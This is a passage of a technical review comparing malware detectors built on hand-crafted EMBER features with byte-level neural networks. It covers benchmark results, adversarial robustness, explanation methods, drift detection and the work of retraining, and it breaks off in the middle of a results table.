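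Some file creation times are forged. The malware CHIMNEYSWEEP, for example, carried false dates between 2010 and 2021. Others are wrong for a harmless reason, since some build systems replace the time with a fixed marker so that the same source code always produces the same file. Creation times gave the right order for 53% of file pairs in the 12-week test set of EMBER2024, barely better than chance. Sorting files over three years is easier, but wrong dates can still be years off.

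EXE-Bench excludes files with impossible dates but keeps those with false dates that look plausible. The overall score on later files is a weighted average that changes little if some files are placed in the wrong period, and all the files were in circulation by April 2022. Wrong dates are a bigger problem for claims about how quickly scores decline, which depend on files being in the right periods.

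Leaving files out is a bigger problem. Of 125,921 Speakeasy files, only 43,504 have a date in one of the ten periods. Raff and Kapoor found that the creation time of malware was typically more than eight years before the file's first appearance, so filtering by date may well discard some kinds of malware more than others. Of the remaining files, 18,864 (43%) are dated between January and April 2022. The score for later files therefore mostly reflects that one period, which has so many files because Trizna collected them in 2022.

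The creation time is also one of the EMBER features, so it could affect the GBDT directly. A creation time of 2019 or later must be false in a file collected by the end of 2017, but every file in the later test has a creation time that late. The trees send all these files, malicious or not, down the branches they learned for late or falsely dated files, which could have raised or lowered the GBDT's F1. MalConv and the FireEye network read the same bytes and may have had the same problem. Raff and Kapoor removed the field from the vector in some of their experiments, and doing the same in EXE-Bench would show how much it matters.

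### Reading the attack scores

The FireEye network scored 0.79 under attack partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and sections that an attacker adds often fall beyond that point. Ponte and colleagues list this as a possible unfair advantage.

The GBDT takes its features from the whole file, so its 0.80 needs another explanation. Ponte and colleagues attribute it to the expert knowledge in the features. The way they pooled the attacks probably helped too. They could directly attack only the GBDT and the five unsmoothed networks, so most of the altered files used to test the GBDT were designed to fool a network. Attacks designed for networks also failed against a GBDT in Demetrio and colleagues' experiments, but content copied from benign programs and chosen to fool a GBDT often succeeds. A determined attacker would probably do better against the GBDT than 0.80 suggests.

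The range of the curve also affects the score. The attacks can add as much as a few megabytes of content. If the maximum were 5 megabytes, limits below 5 kilobytes would cover only a thousandth of the range. The score therefore gives little information about attackers who change only a few bytes, the case in which Demetrio and colleagues found MalConv weakest. ResNet18 did badly even against those small changes. Added content forms a solid block in the picture, which disrupts the network's filters.

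All six smoothing methods lowered the attack scores of the two better networks, MalConv's from 0.18 to between 0.05 and 0.14 and the FireEye network's from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62. The proofs behind these methods usually cover changes of about a hundred bytes, far fewer than the attacks added. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because, once an attacker has padded a file with benign sections, many of the pieces or copies that vote on it contain mostly benign material. They did not attack the smoothed detectors directly, because that would have taken too much computation, so the smoothed detectors' scores are, if anything, too high.

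### Detectors that EXE-Bench leaves out

Only one of the 30 detectors uses hand-crafted features, and it is also the only one that uses decision trees, so the benchmark alone cannot show whether the features or the trees made it last longer. Training a neural network on EMBER vectors would separate the two effects. The Android results of Kamol and colleagues suggest the features were responsible, since trees and networks that used the same features lost similar amounts of accuracy over the years.

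The networks may also have done worse because Ponte and colleagues trained them all with the same learning rate and batch size. The Avast network scored only 0.78 on fresh files and 0.03 on later ones, although Eljamal and Hendawi got 98% accuracy from the same design. Even in EXE-Bench, the version that votes on fixed-size pieces reached 0.95 on fresh files. The plain version evidently failed to train properly, and other networks may have lost a little accuracy in the same way, unnoticed. A GBDT is less sensitive to such choices, as the untuned one in 2018 showed.

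Duplicate files probably inflate detection scores on new data, but not by much. Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Raw Bytes* that 1.9 million malicious programs from SOREL-20M contained only 720,000 distinct pieces of executable code. After they removed the duplicates, MalConv2's accuracy at telling malware from benign files fell only from 97.6% to 97.0%. The correlation between the malware families it predicted and the true families fell much more, from 0.79 to 0.60.

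EXE-Bench has no transformers, because training them takes too much graphics memory. Ponte and colleagues cite Kurlandski and colleagues, whose larger networks detected malware about as well as the ones in the benchmark but took almost seven times as long per file as MalConv. Training these larger networks to predict missing parts of code before training them to recognise malware improved results by 1.1% on average across several tasks. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) puts the larger networks' best ROC AUC for detection at 0.996, on code that software had translated back into something like C. MalConv2 reached the same figure from raw bytes after the duplicates were removed, without this translation, which takes about 14 seconds per file.

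A pretrained network might still hold up better as malware changes. In *MalwarePT*, Vasan, Nie and colleagues pretrained a transformer on the code sections of Windows programs and tested it on malware that changed over time. It did better than other networks, and they describe it as a complement to detectors that use hand-crafted features. This suggests that it uses different evidence, and perhaps that it did not clearly beat those detectors.

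Dynamic analysis is missing too, and it may matter more than the choice between the two kinds of static detector. Trizna ran programs in an emulator, software that imitates Windows and records the functions a program calls. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a network using EMBER features alone caught 57% of the malware in the second round of files. Adding the recorded calls and the file's location on the user's computer raised this to 86%. But emulating a file took 12 seconds on average, and more than a third of the second-round files failed to run in the emulator.

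The training data is old. Ponte and colleagues name SOREL-20M and EMBER2024 as newer sources that others could add without changing the method. A detector retrained in 2021 would have done much better on files from early 2022, whether it used hand-crafted or learned features.

### What this does to the maintenance argument

The paper that introduced MalConv argued that hand-crafted features need constant upkeep because malware authors adapt, and that learning from bytes would remove this work. EXE-Bench comes close to testing the first claim directly. Anderson and Roth published their features in April 2018, so they could not have chosen them to suit the malware of 2019 to 2022. Although nobody revised these features for the test, they outlasted everything the networks learned from the same files. Both kinds of features decayed, but the learned ones decayed faster for most of the networks.

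This makes sense if a network's learned features are also a fixed list once training ends, chosen by an algorithm instead of an expert and fitted closely to the bytes of files from 2017. An expert's choices tend to be more general. The size of a section or the number of imported functions is meaningful for any Windows program, while a filter that responds to a particular run of 500 bytes may be useless once malware authors rebuild their code.

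Ponte and colleagues propose a related explanation, that headers and import tables change less over the years than code and data do. They point out that networks voting on fixed-size pieces of a file did well on later files, and suggest that such voting gives the headers more weight. Their results offer little support for this, since voting lowered the score on later files for MalConv (from 0.52 to 0.45), NGramConv (0.70 to 0.63) and the FireEye network (0.67 to 0.66). It raised the score only for the Avast network, which had failed to train without it.

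EXE-Bench didn't retrain any detectors, so it doesn't settle the second half of the argument, about the effort of keeping a detector up to date. A retrained network can learn new features that an EMBER vector can't represent, which is the advantage the network's designers had in mind. How much this matters depends on how often old features stop being enough. When Chen and colleagues retrained detectors every month, on Android and on EMBER data, the original features did as well as updated ones. If that also holds for longer periods on Windows, a team with hand-crafted features could mostly leave them unchanged and retrain the classifier. Training the classifier took four minutes in EXE-Bench once the features were ready.

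## What an analyst can learn from each kind of detector

Once a detector flags a file, somebody has to decide whether to quarantine it, dismiss the alarm or investigate. Full investigations are slow, so analysts work through a queue and need to know where to begin. The most useful alarm comes with a reason they can check, such as an imported function that intercepts keystrokes. Analysts also benefit from knowing which part of the file to open first and whether the file resembles a malware family that others have documented.

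Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues write in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* that the lack of explanation is generally seen as a weakness of machine learning in security work. According to *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in security, developers can also use explanations to check whether a malware classifier relies on relevant features or on coincidental patterns in its training data.

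### Dividing a score among named features

Drebin's weights already divide its score among names, but in a GBDT one feature's effect can depend on another. SHAP handles this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected score:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

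Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

Suppose a detector uses only high entropy and a missing signature. Its expected output is 0.1 when neither is known, 0.4 with the entropy alone, 0.2 with the signature alone, and 0.8 with both. The contribution of the entropy is

$$\phi_{\text{entropy}} = \tfrac12(0.4-0.1) + \tfrac12(0.8-0.2) = 0.45$$

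The missing signature gets 0.25, and the two together account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8. An analyst can check both facts in a few minutes.

Attributions may also give a clue to a file's malware family. *EMBERSim* (2023) took groups of files that share a tag and compared their feature rankings with those of single files that a similarity search had given the same tag. The rank correlation stayed above 0.3, which the paper calls moderate and not definitive. This correlation is too weak to be used for assigning a file to a family.

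### When the names mislead

Many entries in an EMBER vector don't correspond to a single named feature, because hashing puts many names into each bin. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) reduces the 2,568 entries of version 3 to ten without losing accuracy on its task of recognising particular families. Seven of the ten were hashed bins, so an analyst would have to go back to the raw features to interpret them.

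Entries that don't use hashing can also be hard to interpret. Two of the ten were cells 116 and 117 of the byte-entropy histogram. If the software numbers the cells row by row from zero, these count the bytes from 64 to 95, mostly capital letters, in windows with an entropy between 3.5 and 4 bits. Even this precise description gives an analyst nothing to investigate. Only the tenth entry, a parser warning, refers to a specific fault in the file.

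Mohseni and colleagues show that SHAP has its own problems with program files. To compute $v(S)$, the software has to fill in the features outside $S$. One of the two common methods takes the missing values from other files chosen at random. This can combine the entropy of a packed file with the byte histogram of an unpacked one, a mixture that no real program would have and that did not appear in the model's training data.

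The other way averages over files that share the known values. This makes the combinations realistic, but it can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a classifier uses only one entropy value, which adds 0.6 to the score, and nine other entries carry exactly the same information. SHAP then gives each of the ten entries 0.06. In general, if $m$ entries carry the same information and the classifier uses only one, that entry keeps $1/m$ of its credit. An unused feature can even switch from evidence that a file is malicious to evidence that it is benign when the dataset changes and the classifier does not.

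Mohseni and colleagues confirmed the dilution on the 2018 EMBER data. They kept two tree-based detectors fixed and added redundant features. The credit moved to the new features almost exactly as the formula predicts, while accuracy stayed the same. They recommend SHAP only as a limited diagnostic, with the data distribution stated and a check by a domain expert. Dilution could also explain some of the monthly turnover in important Android features that Haque and colleagues measured with SHAP.

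An attribution can correctly identify the feature that triggered an alarm even if that feature is only coincidentally linked to malware, as high entropy is in many training sets. The analyst can at least see that this is a bad reason and dismiss the alarm. Readable features also help outsiders evade a detector, as the Cylance bypass showed.

### The regions that MalConv marks

MalConv has no named features, but its designers wanted it to help analysts. Because it uses max pooling, software can look up which window of bytes produced each filter's strongest response. The resulting sparse activation map marks at most 128 windows, which cover up to 64,000 bytes of a file that can be 2,000,000 bytes long. The sign of each response shows whether the window counted towards a malicious or a benign verdict.

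*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* made such maps for 224 files chosen at random from its public test set, then used a parsing library to find which part of the file each marked window lay in.

| Part of the file | Share of regions counted as malicious | Share of regions counted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| PE header | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Code sections (.text and CODE) | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Data sections (.data and .rdata) | 4.0% | 3.5% |
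| UPX1, the packed data of the packer UPX | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The remaining regions were elsewhere, for example in the resources. The published counts add up to 45,522 regions, but 224 files can have at most 28,672, so the two columns must overlap. This makes the split between malicious and benign regions hard to interpret.

The researchers concluded that MalConv uses more kinds of information than byte n-gram models do. Since UPX1 appeared on both the benign and malicious sides, they also hoped that the network had not learned to equate packing with malice. MalConv's many false alarms in the UPX experiment in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* suggest that it had.

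These maps are better for finding where to look than for learning why. The headers of a typical program take up about 1,000 bytes, so more than half of the marked regions are probably the same two or three windows. Each of those windows holds dozens of fields, and the maps do not show which ones mattered.

Integrated gradients gives a different picture of the same design. This method moves from an empty file to the real one in small steps and averages how strongly the score responds to each byte along the way. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) applied it to MalConv and the FireEye network, using 210 malicious and 210 benign files.

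| Network and files | Code | Gaps between sections | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| MalConv, benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| FireEye network, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |
| FireEye network, benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |

A network that draws up to 41% of its evidence from the unused filler in these gaps has learned a coincidental pattern. Unlike the hand-crafted feature "high entropy", this pattern has no name from which an analyst could recognize the problem. The study is small, though, and all the benign files came from the system folder of one Windows 11 installation, so their filler may reflect Microsoft's build tools. Perasso and colleagues also caution that large sections get a larger share of the evidence because of their size.

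For malicious files, the table attributes at most a third of MalConv's evidence to the PE header and everything else combined, whereas the activation maps put about 60% in the header alone. The two versions of MalConv were trained on different data, and one method counts windows while the other weighs bytes, but an analyst would still start in a different place depending on the method.

### What the FireEye network learned

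Location alone does not show what a network has recognised, so Coull and Gardner traced the learned features of the FireEye network back to things a malware analyst would recognise. They compared the three versions whose test results differed unexpectedly: one trained on 7 million files, one on 15 million, and one on the same 15 million with dropout.

They began with the embedding. The layers above process bytes with similar embeddings in much the same way, so a byte far from all the others must have a special role. The 7-million version had 13 such outliers, the 15-million version 31, and the dropout version 158. The first two versions shared several outliers, including the letters "e", "o" and "t", the values 0 to 3, which often stand for processor registers, and the call instruction E8. These bytes suggest that the networks detect text and jumps between pieces of code.

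Coull and Gardner then examined the 96 filters of the first layer by recording the 100 strongest responses in each of 4,000 files. They parsed and disassembled six files from the ransomware families WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit to see what had set off the most active filters. Most of these filters responded either to text, especially the names of imported functions, or to short runs of common instructions.

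The filters became narrower from one version to the next. In the 7-million version, a filter that detected "C", "r" and "@" responded to a group of encryption functions, such as CryptEncrypt and CryptGenKey. In the dropout version, one filter responded only to the word "Directory", and the most active filter responded only to padding between sections. Some filters also detected the instructions that pass values to a Windows function just before the program calls it. But the network cannot follow addresses through the file, so it cannot connect the name of an imported function with the place where the program calls it.

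Finally, Coull and Gardner measured how much each byte contributed to the final score, using a version of SHAP for neural networks, and joined neighbouring bytes that pushed the score in the same direction. For the WannaCry worm, they could match many of the most influential segments to familiar properties of program files. The table lists these properties beside their closest equivalents in EMBER.

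| Learned feature | Closest hand-crafted feature | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum set to zero | Header fields | Much malware has an incorrect checksum |
| No certificate | Data directories and signature | No publisher vouches for the file |
| Import and export tables of a second program inside the file | Count of the letters "MZ" | The file may install another program |
| Names such as CreateServiceA | Hashed imports | The program can install a background service |
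| Data section over ten times larger in memory than on disk | Ratio of section sizes | The program may reserve room for unpacked content |
| Rich header present | Rich header entries | Microsoft's linker built the file |

Coull and Gardner were at first puzzled that the Rich header pushed the score towards benign, because the network should not have been able to learn anything from its encrypted, random-looking contents. They suspect that the network detects the fixed text that follows the encrypted part. The header's presence is useful evidence because much malware is built with tools that don't add one, such as Delphi. The network had apparently learned to identify the linker indirectly, and experts also use the linker as a feature.

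Almost everything in the table concerns the file's structure or the names in it. The instruction patterns from the first layer were no longer among the important features of the whole network, so even an analyst who understood this detector perfectly would have learned little from it about what WannaCry's code does. The detailed evidence also covers only a few ransomware files.

### Why more general features detected less

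Dropout made the learned features more general. The strongest first-layer responses came mostly from malware in the other two versions, but in the dropout version 55% came from malware and 45% from benign files. The dropout version's responses were also spread through the whole file instead of clustering in the headers of malicious files.

Yet the dropout version was worse at detecting malware. A feature that is equally common in malware and benign software does not help tell them apart, however reliably the network detects it. Programs of every kind create directories, so a filter for "Directory" separates the two classes poorly. The use of the checksum shifted in the same way. The other two versions treated a checksum of zero as a sign of malware, while the dropout version treated a nonzero checksum as a sign of a benign file.

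Coull and Gardner suggest that the presence or absence of signs of malware is strong evidence for both classes, much as it is for antivirus signatures. They also considered whether the dropout version needed more training, but its validation error had already stopped falling. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions trained on the same 15 million files, because they differ only in dropout.

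### Parsing returns as part of the explanation

Each of these interpretations depended on knowledge of the file format, the kind of expertise that the designers of byte-level detectors had set out to avoid. The MalConv researchers needed a parser to find out that a window lay in the header, and they could parse most but not all of their files. Perasso and colleagues had to know which bytes a program does not use. Coull and Gardner used a parser and a disassembler, and Gardner is a professional reverse engineer.

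A detector with hand-crafted features has to parse every file it scans, and a parsing error can change the verdict. With a byte-level detector, an analyst needs the parser only for the files under investigation, and a parsing error can affect the explanation but not the score. A team that wants to act on the byte-level detector's alarms still has to maintain the parsers and employ people who understand their output.

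### Rules that show how a family changed

Several projects in 2026 tried to build detectors that produce readable output themselves. Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, used RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if-then rules, to describe six malware families. Each rule is a list of conditions, such as one feature being equal to 72 and another being between 10 and 48. When a family changed, they learned new rules and measured the share of files on which the old and new sets disagreed. An analyst can compare the two sets to see which conditions changed.

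The researchers simulated the change by using software to modify the malware until it evaded a classifier trained on EMBER features. Their method correctly judged whether a family had changed in 442 of 480 runs, or 92.08% (ten runs for each combination of six families and eight feature vector sizes). It made no errors for two families and 18 in 80 runs for DCRat. The threshold for "changed" lies halfway between the typical distance within the original family and the distance to its modified version, so setting it requires examples of the modified family. The published example names its features only f1, f2 and f3, so it doesn't show how readable the rules would be in practice.

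Kalný and colleagues tested a similar idea on real malware from EMBER2024. They trained small decision trees on successive two-month windows, turned the trees into rules, and checked whether changes in the rules correlated with changes in accuracy. When the trees separated one malware family from another, the best measure had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy. When they separated a family from benign files, the strongest average correlation was only about 0.2 in absolute value, and one measure had a correlation of 0.8 for the wacatac family but −0.85 for cosmu.

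With so few windows, correlations are bound to be noisy. The study also dated files by their creation times, which are often wrong in this dataset, and discarded only about 10% of the samples as unreliable. Some files probably ended up in the wrong window, which would weaken any real correlation. Since seven of the ten features are hashed bins, a rule can show that a family changed its libraries but not which new ones it uses.

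### Functions as explanations

Imported functions have names that analysts already know. Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi Scanner*, trained a small convolutional network on the list of functions that a program imports, in the order of the import table rather than the order in which the program calls them. A separate set of rules turns the same list into plain warnings. For example, importing two or more functions that write into other programs or start code in them triggers a warning of "process injection", with a link to the matching entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

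On a test set of 38,073 files, the network was 95.35% accurate. It wrongly flagged 758 of 19,037 benign files, or 4.0%. (The paper reports 2.0% because it divides by all the test files.) The network detected 94.7% of the malware in the test set, but only 89.1% of 5,647 samples from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of recent malware. In a test on 106 malicious programs, it detected 97% when the files were unpacked and 92% when the same files were packed with UPX. The researchers split their main dataset without regard to time and leave a time-ordered test to future work.

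The rules work independently of the network, so their warnings do not explain its verdict, and an analyst who takes them as the reason for an alarm could easily be wrong. The network scored the installer of the Chrome browser as benign, for example, but the rules warned of functions that can detect a debugger. Both results can be right, since the rules list what a program can do and the network estimates whether it is malicious. Packing is also a problem, because a packed file's import table mostly shows the functions of the unpacking routine.

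*AsmRAG* picks one function in the program's code for the analyst to open. It chooses the function with the greatest total similarity to functions from the suspected family, because the closest single match to known malware would often be routine helper code that many programs share. A language model then compares that function with code from the family and describes what they have in common, such as the same method for generating the addresses of control servers. Of all these methods, this comes closest to giving a reason, a region and a family at once, but the analyst has to check the model's description against the code.

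### Checking explanations as malware changes

An explanation can become unreliable along with the detector it describes. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose a system that looks for this. It ranks each week's files by the estimated probability that they are malicious and attributes each score to features. It then translates the top features into ATT&CK techniques and compares them with reference techniques for the same file, which come from the expert-written rules of capa. The consistency score is

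$$C = \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|}$$

where $M$ is the set of techniques from the explanation and $R$ is the reference set. If the explanation gives two techniques and both are among three in the reference set, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The system reports a file as "not interpretable" if none of its top features corresponds to a behaviour, and hashed bins could make this common.

Two further checks look for drift. One flags a file when the detector's score for it is unusual compared with scores for earlier files. The other compares each week's files with those from a fixed earlier period and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

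Alharbi and Syed have published a design and a test plan but no results. They plan to train on 52 weeks of EMBER2024, test on the next 12, and check whether the detector misclassifies files with low consistency scores more often. As a control, they will shuffle the links between features and techniques to measure how much agreement arises by chance. They point out that a high score makes an explanation plausible but does not make the verdict correct. The drift checks may show little, since Joyce and colleagues saw hardly any loss of accuracy over the same 12 weeks. If nothing changes, Alharbi and Syed plan to switch to an older dataset.

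## What it takes to update each kind of detector

To update a detector, a team has to notice that accuracy is falling, get labels for recent files, decide whether the features still suit those files, retrain the model, and check that the new version doesn't raise more false alarms. Only some of these steps take about the same effort for both kinds of detector.

| Step | Hand-crafted features | Features learned from bytes |
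|---|---|---|
| Notice the decline | Monitor errors, scores or named features | Monitor errors, scores or unnamed internal signals |
| Get labels | Antivirus verdicts or an analyst's review | The same |
| Change the features | Edit the extraction code and run it again on stored files | Change the training files |
| Retrain | Minutes | Half a day to a month |
| Check for new false alarms | Test on recent benign files, then look up which features caused the alarms | Run the same test, with less help in finding the cause |

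### Noticing the decline

The most direct sign of decline is a rising error rate, but a team can't count errors until it has labels, which arrive late. It can instead watch for changes in the files themselves. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, did this with a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns from unlabeled files what typical ones look like and treats the rest as outliers. They sorted Android malware by date into batches of 50, trained the model on one batch, and computed

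$$r = \frac{\text{number of outliers}}{\text{number of typical files}}$$

for that batch and the next. If $r$ changes by more than a set threshold, the software reports drift.

Suppose the model finds 5 outliers in the first batch, so that $r$ = 5/45 = 0.11, and 15 in the second, so that $r$ = 15/35 = 0.43. The increase of 0.32 exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so it counts as drift.

Label-free monitoring can detect only changes in what the files look like. It may flag a new compiler that doesn't make the detector less accurate, and miss a feature that no longer indicates malware.

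The method works on any list of numbers, including the 128 maxima inside MalConv, but a developer can look up what changed only when the features are hand-crafted. For example, a sudden shift in linker versions probably means that a new build tool has come out.

### Getting labels

Both kinds of detector need labels for recent files. Antivirus verdicts require little work but take weeks to several months to settle, according to studies that Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) cite in *SEED*. An analyst can review about 80 files a day, according to the same paper. In active learning, the software ranks new files by how much their labels would help, and the analyst labels only those at the top.

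A small number of new labels can improve a detector. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a GBDT with EMBER features on the first month of BODMAS, a public collection of Windows programs whose malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020. They tested it on the next 12 months. Without updates, it caught 93.6% of the malware on average. When they retrained it every month with labels for another 1% of the previous month's files, it caught 95.8%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

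In their data, 1% is about 66 files a month, less than a day's work at 80 files a day. But a full analysis takes 10 hours per file, so fully analyzing all 66 would take 660 hours. Labeling time therefore depends mostly on how many files need more than a quick review.

Complex methods for selecting which files to label may add little. Saul and colleagues picked their 1% at random because the BODMAS paper had reported that this worked about as well as more complex methods. Some selection rules do harm. Amalapuram and colleagues first chose the files least similar to any labeled file, a common approach, but most of these were benign, and the classifier became biased. They got better results by choosing files similar to the labeled ones, half near malware and half near benign programs.

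Byte-level networks may need more labels than this, since MalConv was still improving when its training set grew to 2 million files. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of detector using the same small number of new labels each month.

### Changing the features

A hand-crafted feature is defined in one place in the code. Cylance's developers could remove the features that were easiest to fake, and a developer who distrusts creation times can delete that entry from the feature vector.

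A byte-level network has no such entry, since the bytes of the creation time pass through the same filters as the rest of the file. Developers can change what the network learns only by changing its training data. To train an n-gram model to recognise code hidden in benign programs, for example, researchers had to generate infected programs. Developers could also blank out a header field before the network reads the file, but they would have to write parsing code to find it.

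Adding a hand-crafted feature also takes work, because an expert has to think of it and the software has to compute it for every file in the training set. The team therefore needs to have kept the original programs. Computing new vectors for 600,000 files would take about 23 hours on one ordinary processor at the speed of the GBDT in EXE-Bench, which presumably spent most of its time per file on feature extraction.

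### Renewing a vocabulary automatically

Some changes to a feature set don't need an expert. *Fast & Furious* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2022) presents an Android detector that updates its own vocabulary. For each type of text in an app, such as permissions or network addresses, the extractor keeps the 100 most frequent words. It gives more weight to words that are common in the app and rare in others.

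The classifier receives apps in the order they first appeared on VirusTotal. It predicts whether each app is malware, then learns from the app's true label, while a drift detector monitors the results. When the drift detector gives a warning, the software starts saving apps. If the detector then confirms drift, the software discards both the vocabulary and the classifier and builds new ones from the saved apps alone. ADWIN and KSWIN, two of the four drift detectors tested, have no warning stage, so with those the software uses a window of recent apps instead.

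The researchers compared this with a simpler method that updates the classifier but keeps the old vocabulary. They used 129,013 apps from the Drebin collection and 284,268 from AndroZoo, a large archive. The table gives the F1 scores with ADWIN and KSWIN.

| Apps | Classifier | ADWIN, update | ADWIN, rebuild | KSWIN, update | KSWIN, rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Random forest | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.830 |
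| Drebin | Linear | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.877 |
| AndroZoo | Random forest | 0.659 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| AndroZoo | Linear | 0.740 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.671 |

Ceschin and colleagues conclude that the feature extractor needs updating as well as the classifier. Their best results came from rebuilding both, but the gain was usually small. Rebuilding did better in ten of the 16 combinations of collection, classifier and drift detector, and the median gain across all 16 was about 0.004. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of updating the vocabulary, because rebuilding discards the old classifier too.

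The paper's headline result is an F1 on the Drebin apps 22 percentage points higher than that of DroidEvolver, which uses its own predictions as labels. Almost all of that gap remained without a new vocabulary, as the linear classifier with ADWIN still beat DroidEvolver by 21.5 points. Ceschin and colleagues used true labels, and they had to write their own version of DroidEvolver because the original code would not run. These results fit the finding of Chen and colleagues that new labels matter much more than new names in the vocabulary.

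### Harvesting features from analysts' rules

Analysts write signatures as part of their normal work, often in YARA, a language for rules that match files. A YARA rule lists strings or byte patterns and a condition for combining them. For example, a rule for the Anubi ransomware requires at least two strings about antivirus products, three from each of two other groups, and six fragments of a command that deletes backups.

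Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Living off the Analyst*, turned such rules into features. A whole rule matches too few files to help a classifier, so they dropped the rules' conditions and made each string or pattern a separate yes-or-no feature. They extracted 19,627 of these sub-signatures from rules in 22 public repositories.

Few of the sub-signatures are informative alone. On the training files of the 2018 EMBER dataset, half of them malicious, none had an accuracy above 65%. To choose a useful combination, the researchers trained a linear classifier that minimises

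$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on file $i$, and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers kept the sub-signatures with nonzero weights. In one version they also gave this classifier the existing detector's score, so it would favour sub-signatures that add information the score lacks.

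They then trained boosted trees on the EMBER features and the chosen sub-signatures together. Accuracy rose from 96.6% as they added sub-signatures, levelling off at around 300. The relative gain was 1.8% at low false positive rates, which the paper gives as 0.01% in one place and below 0.01 (1%) in another.

Some features stayed useful for years. For example, feature selection kept a file path from a 2015 malware campaign for a dataset whose malware first appeared in 2018. But Gupta and colleagues did not filter the rules by date, so some rules may be newer than the 2018 test files and may rely on knowledge that was not available to a detector in 2018.

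The method adds analysts' existing work to the feature vector. A byte-level network can't take in a rule directly, so a team could only use the rule to find matching files and add them to the training set.

### Retraining

Ponte and colleagues trained their GBDT on about 600,000 files in 4 minutes. Each update can reuse the feature vectors of older files, so the software only has to extract features from new ones, which would take about two hours for 50,000 files.

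A byte-level network must reread every file on each pass through the data. MalConv needed ten days to train on a set of that size and a month to train on 2 million files. MalConv2 would take about 12 hours for ten passes over the smaller set, or 41 hours with global channel gating.

Adversarial training takes even longer. The fastest method that Ponte and colleagues found in earlier work needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months. A team that relies on adversarial training would have to repeat much of this work at every update.

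When retraining takes days, it helps to know when a team can skip it. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested this with classifiers that had to tell apart five Android malware families, using 23,190 samples in all. In each batch of 50, the first 30 samples were available for training and the other 20 for testing. The table shows the results for a neural network.

| When the network retrains | Average accuracy | Trainings saved |
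|---|---|---|
| Never after the first batch | 82.5% | Nearly all |
| When a statistical test finds a difference between batches | 93.8% | 69% |
| When the one-class model reports drift | 94.9% | 65% |
| When the quality of the clusters in the data changes | 94.8% | 58% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |

With the one-class model, the network kept most of the benefit of constant retraining with about a third of the computation. The reported accuracies are too high because the researchers tuned every network on the samples used to test it, as they acknowledge. The experiment also included no benign apps, so it did not measure false alarms.

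Skipping two out of every three retrainings could save weeks of training for a byte-level network, but it saves almost nothing except labeling work for a GBDT that trains in 4 minutes.

### Forgetting and replay

A team can also save time by training the existing network further on new files alone. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from new data damages what the network learned before. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new files, so if a malware family is missing from them, the filters that recognise it can come to detect other patterns without raising the training error.

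Forgetting matters because old malware comes back. Amalapuram and colleagues point out that families reuse code and reappear. Something similar happened in the vocabulary of Ceschin and colleagues, where the system message for an incoming text dropped out and returned many times as Google and malware authors fought over access to text messages.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes a sample of old labeled files into the new training data. If the network starts to misclassify an old family, its training error rises and the training algorithm corrects the weights. A GBDT rebuilt from the whole archive doesn't have this problem, because the old files are still in its training set. Rebuilding takes 4 minutes, so a team can do it for every update.

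SEED combines replay with a small number of labels. Each training step uses labeled files from the current month, unlabeled files from the same month, and old labeled files from a memory. The method looks for a similar labeled file for each unlabeled one and trains the network to give both the same output. If the outputs are $p$ and $q$, each a pair of probabilities for benign and malicious, the penalty is

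$$-\log(p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2)$$

For outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 0.74 and the penalty is 0.30. The penalty approaches zero when the network confidently assigns both files to the same class.

SEED also limits how far new files can push the weights in directions that mattered for old malware. It stores those directions as vectors $m_j$ of length 1 at right angles to each other, and removes them from each correction $g$:

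$$g' = g - \sum_j (g \cdot m_j)\, m_j$$

If $g$ is (3, 4) and the only stored direction is (1, 0), the network applies (0, 4), so the first weight, which mattered for the old malware, does not change.

Replay can also preserve mistakes, because the network keeps training on the same wrong labels. Amalapuram and colleagues therefore tried waiting one, three or 11 months before adding new files to the memory, to give the labels time to settle.

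The next table compares SEED with HCL, an earlier method that learns by contrasting pairs of labeled files. The scores are PR AUCs, averaged over the test months.

| Data | Test months | HCL, all labels | HCL, 20% of labels | SEED, 20% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
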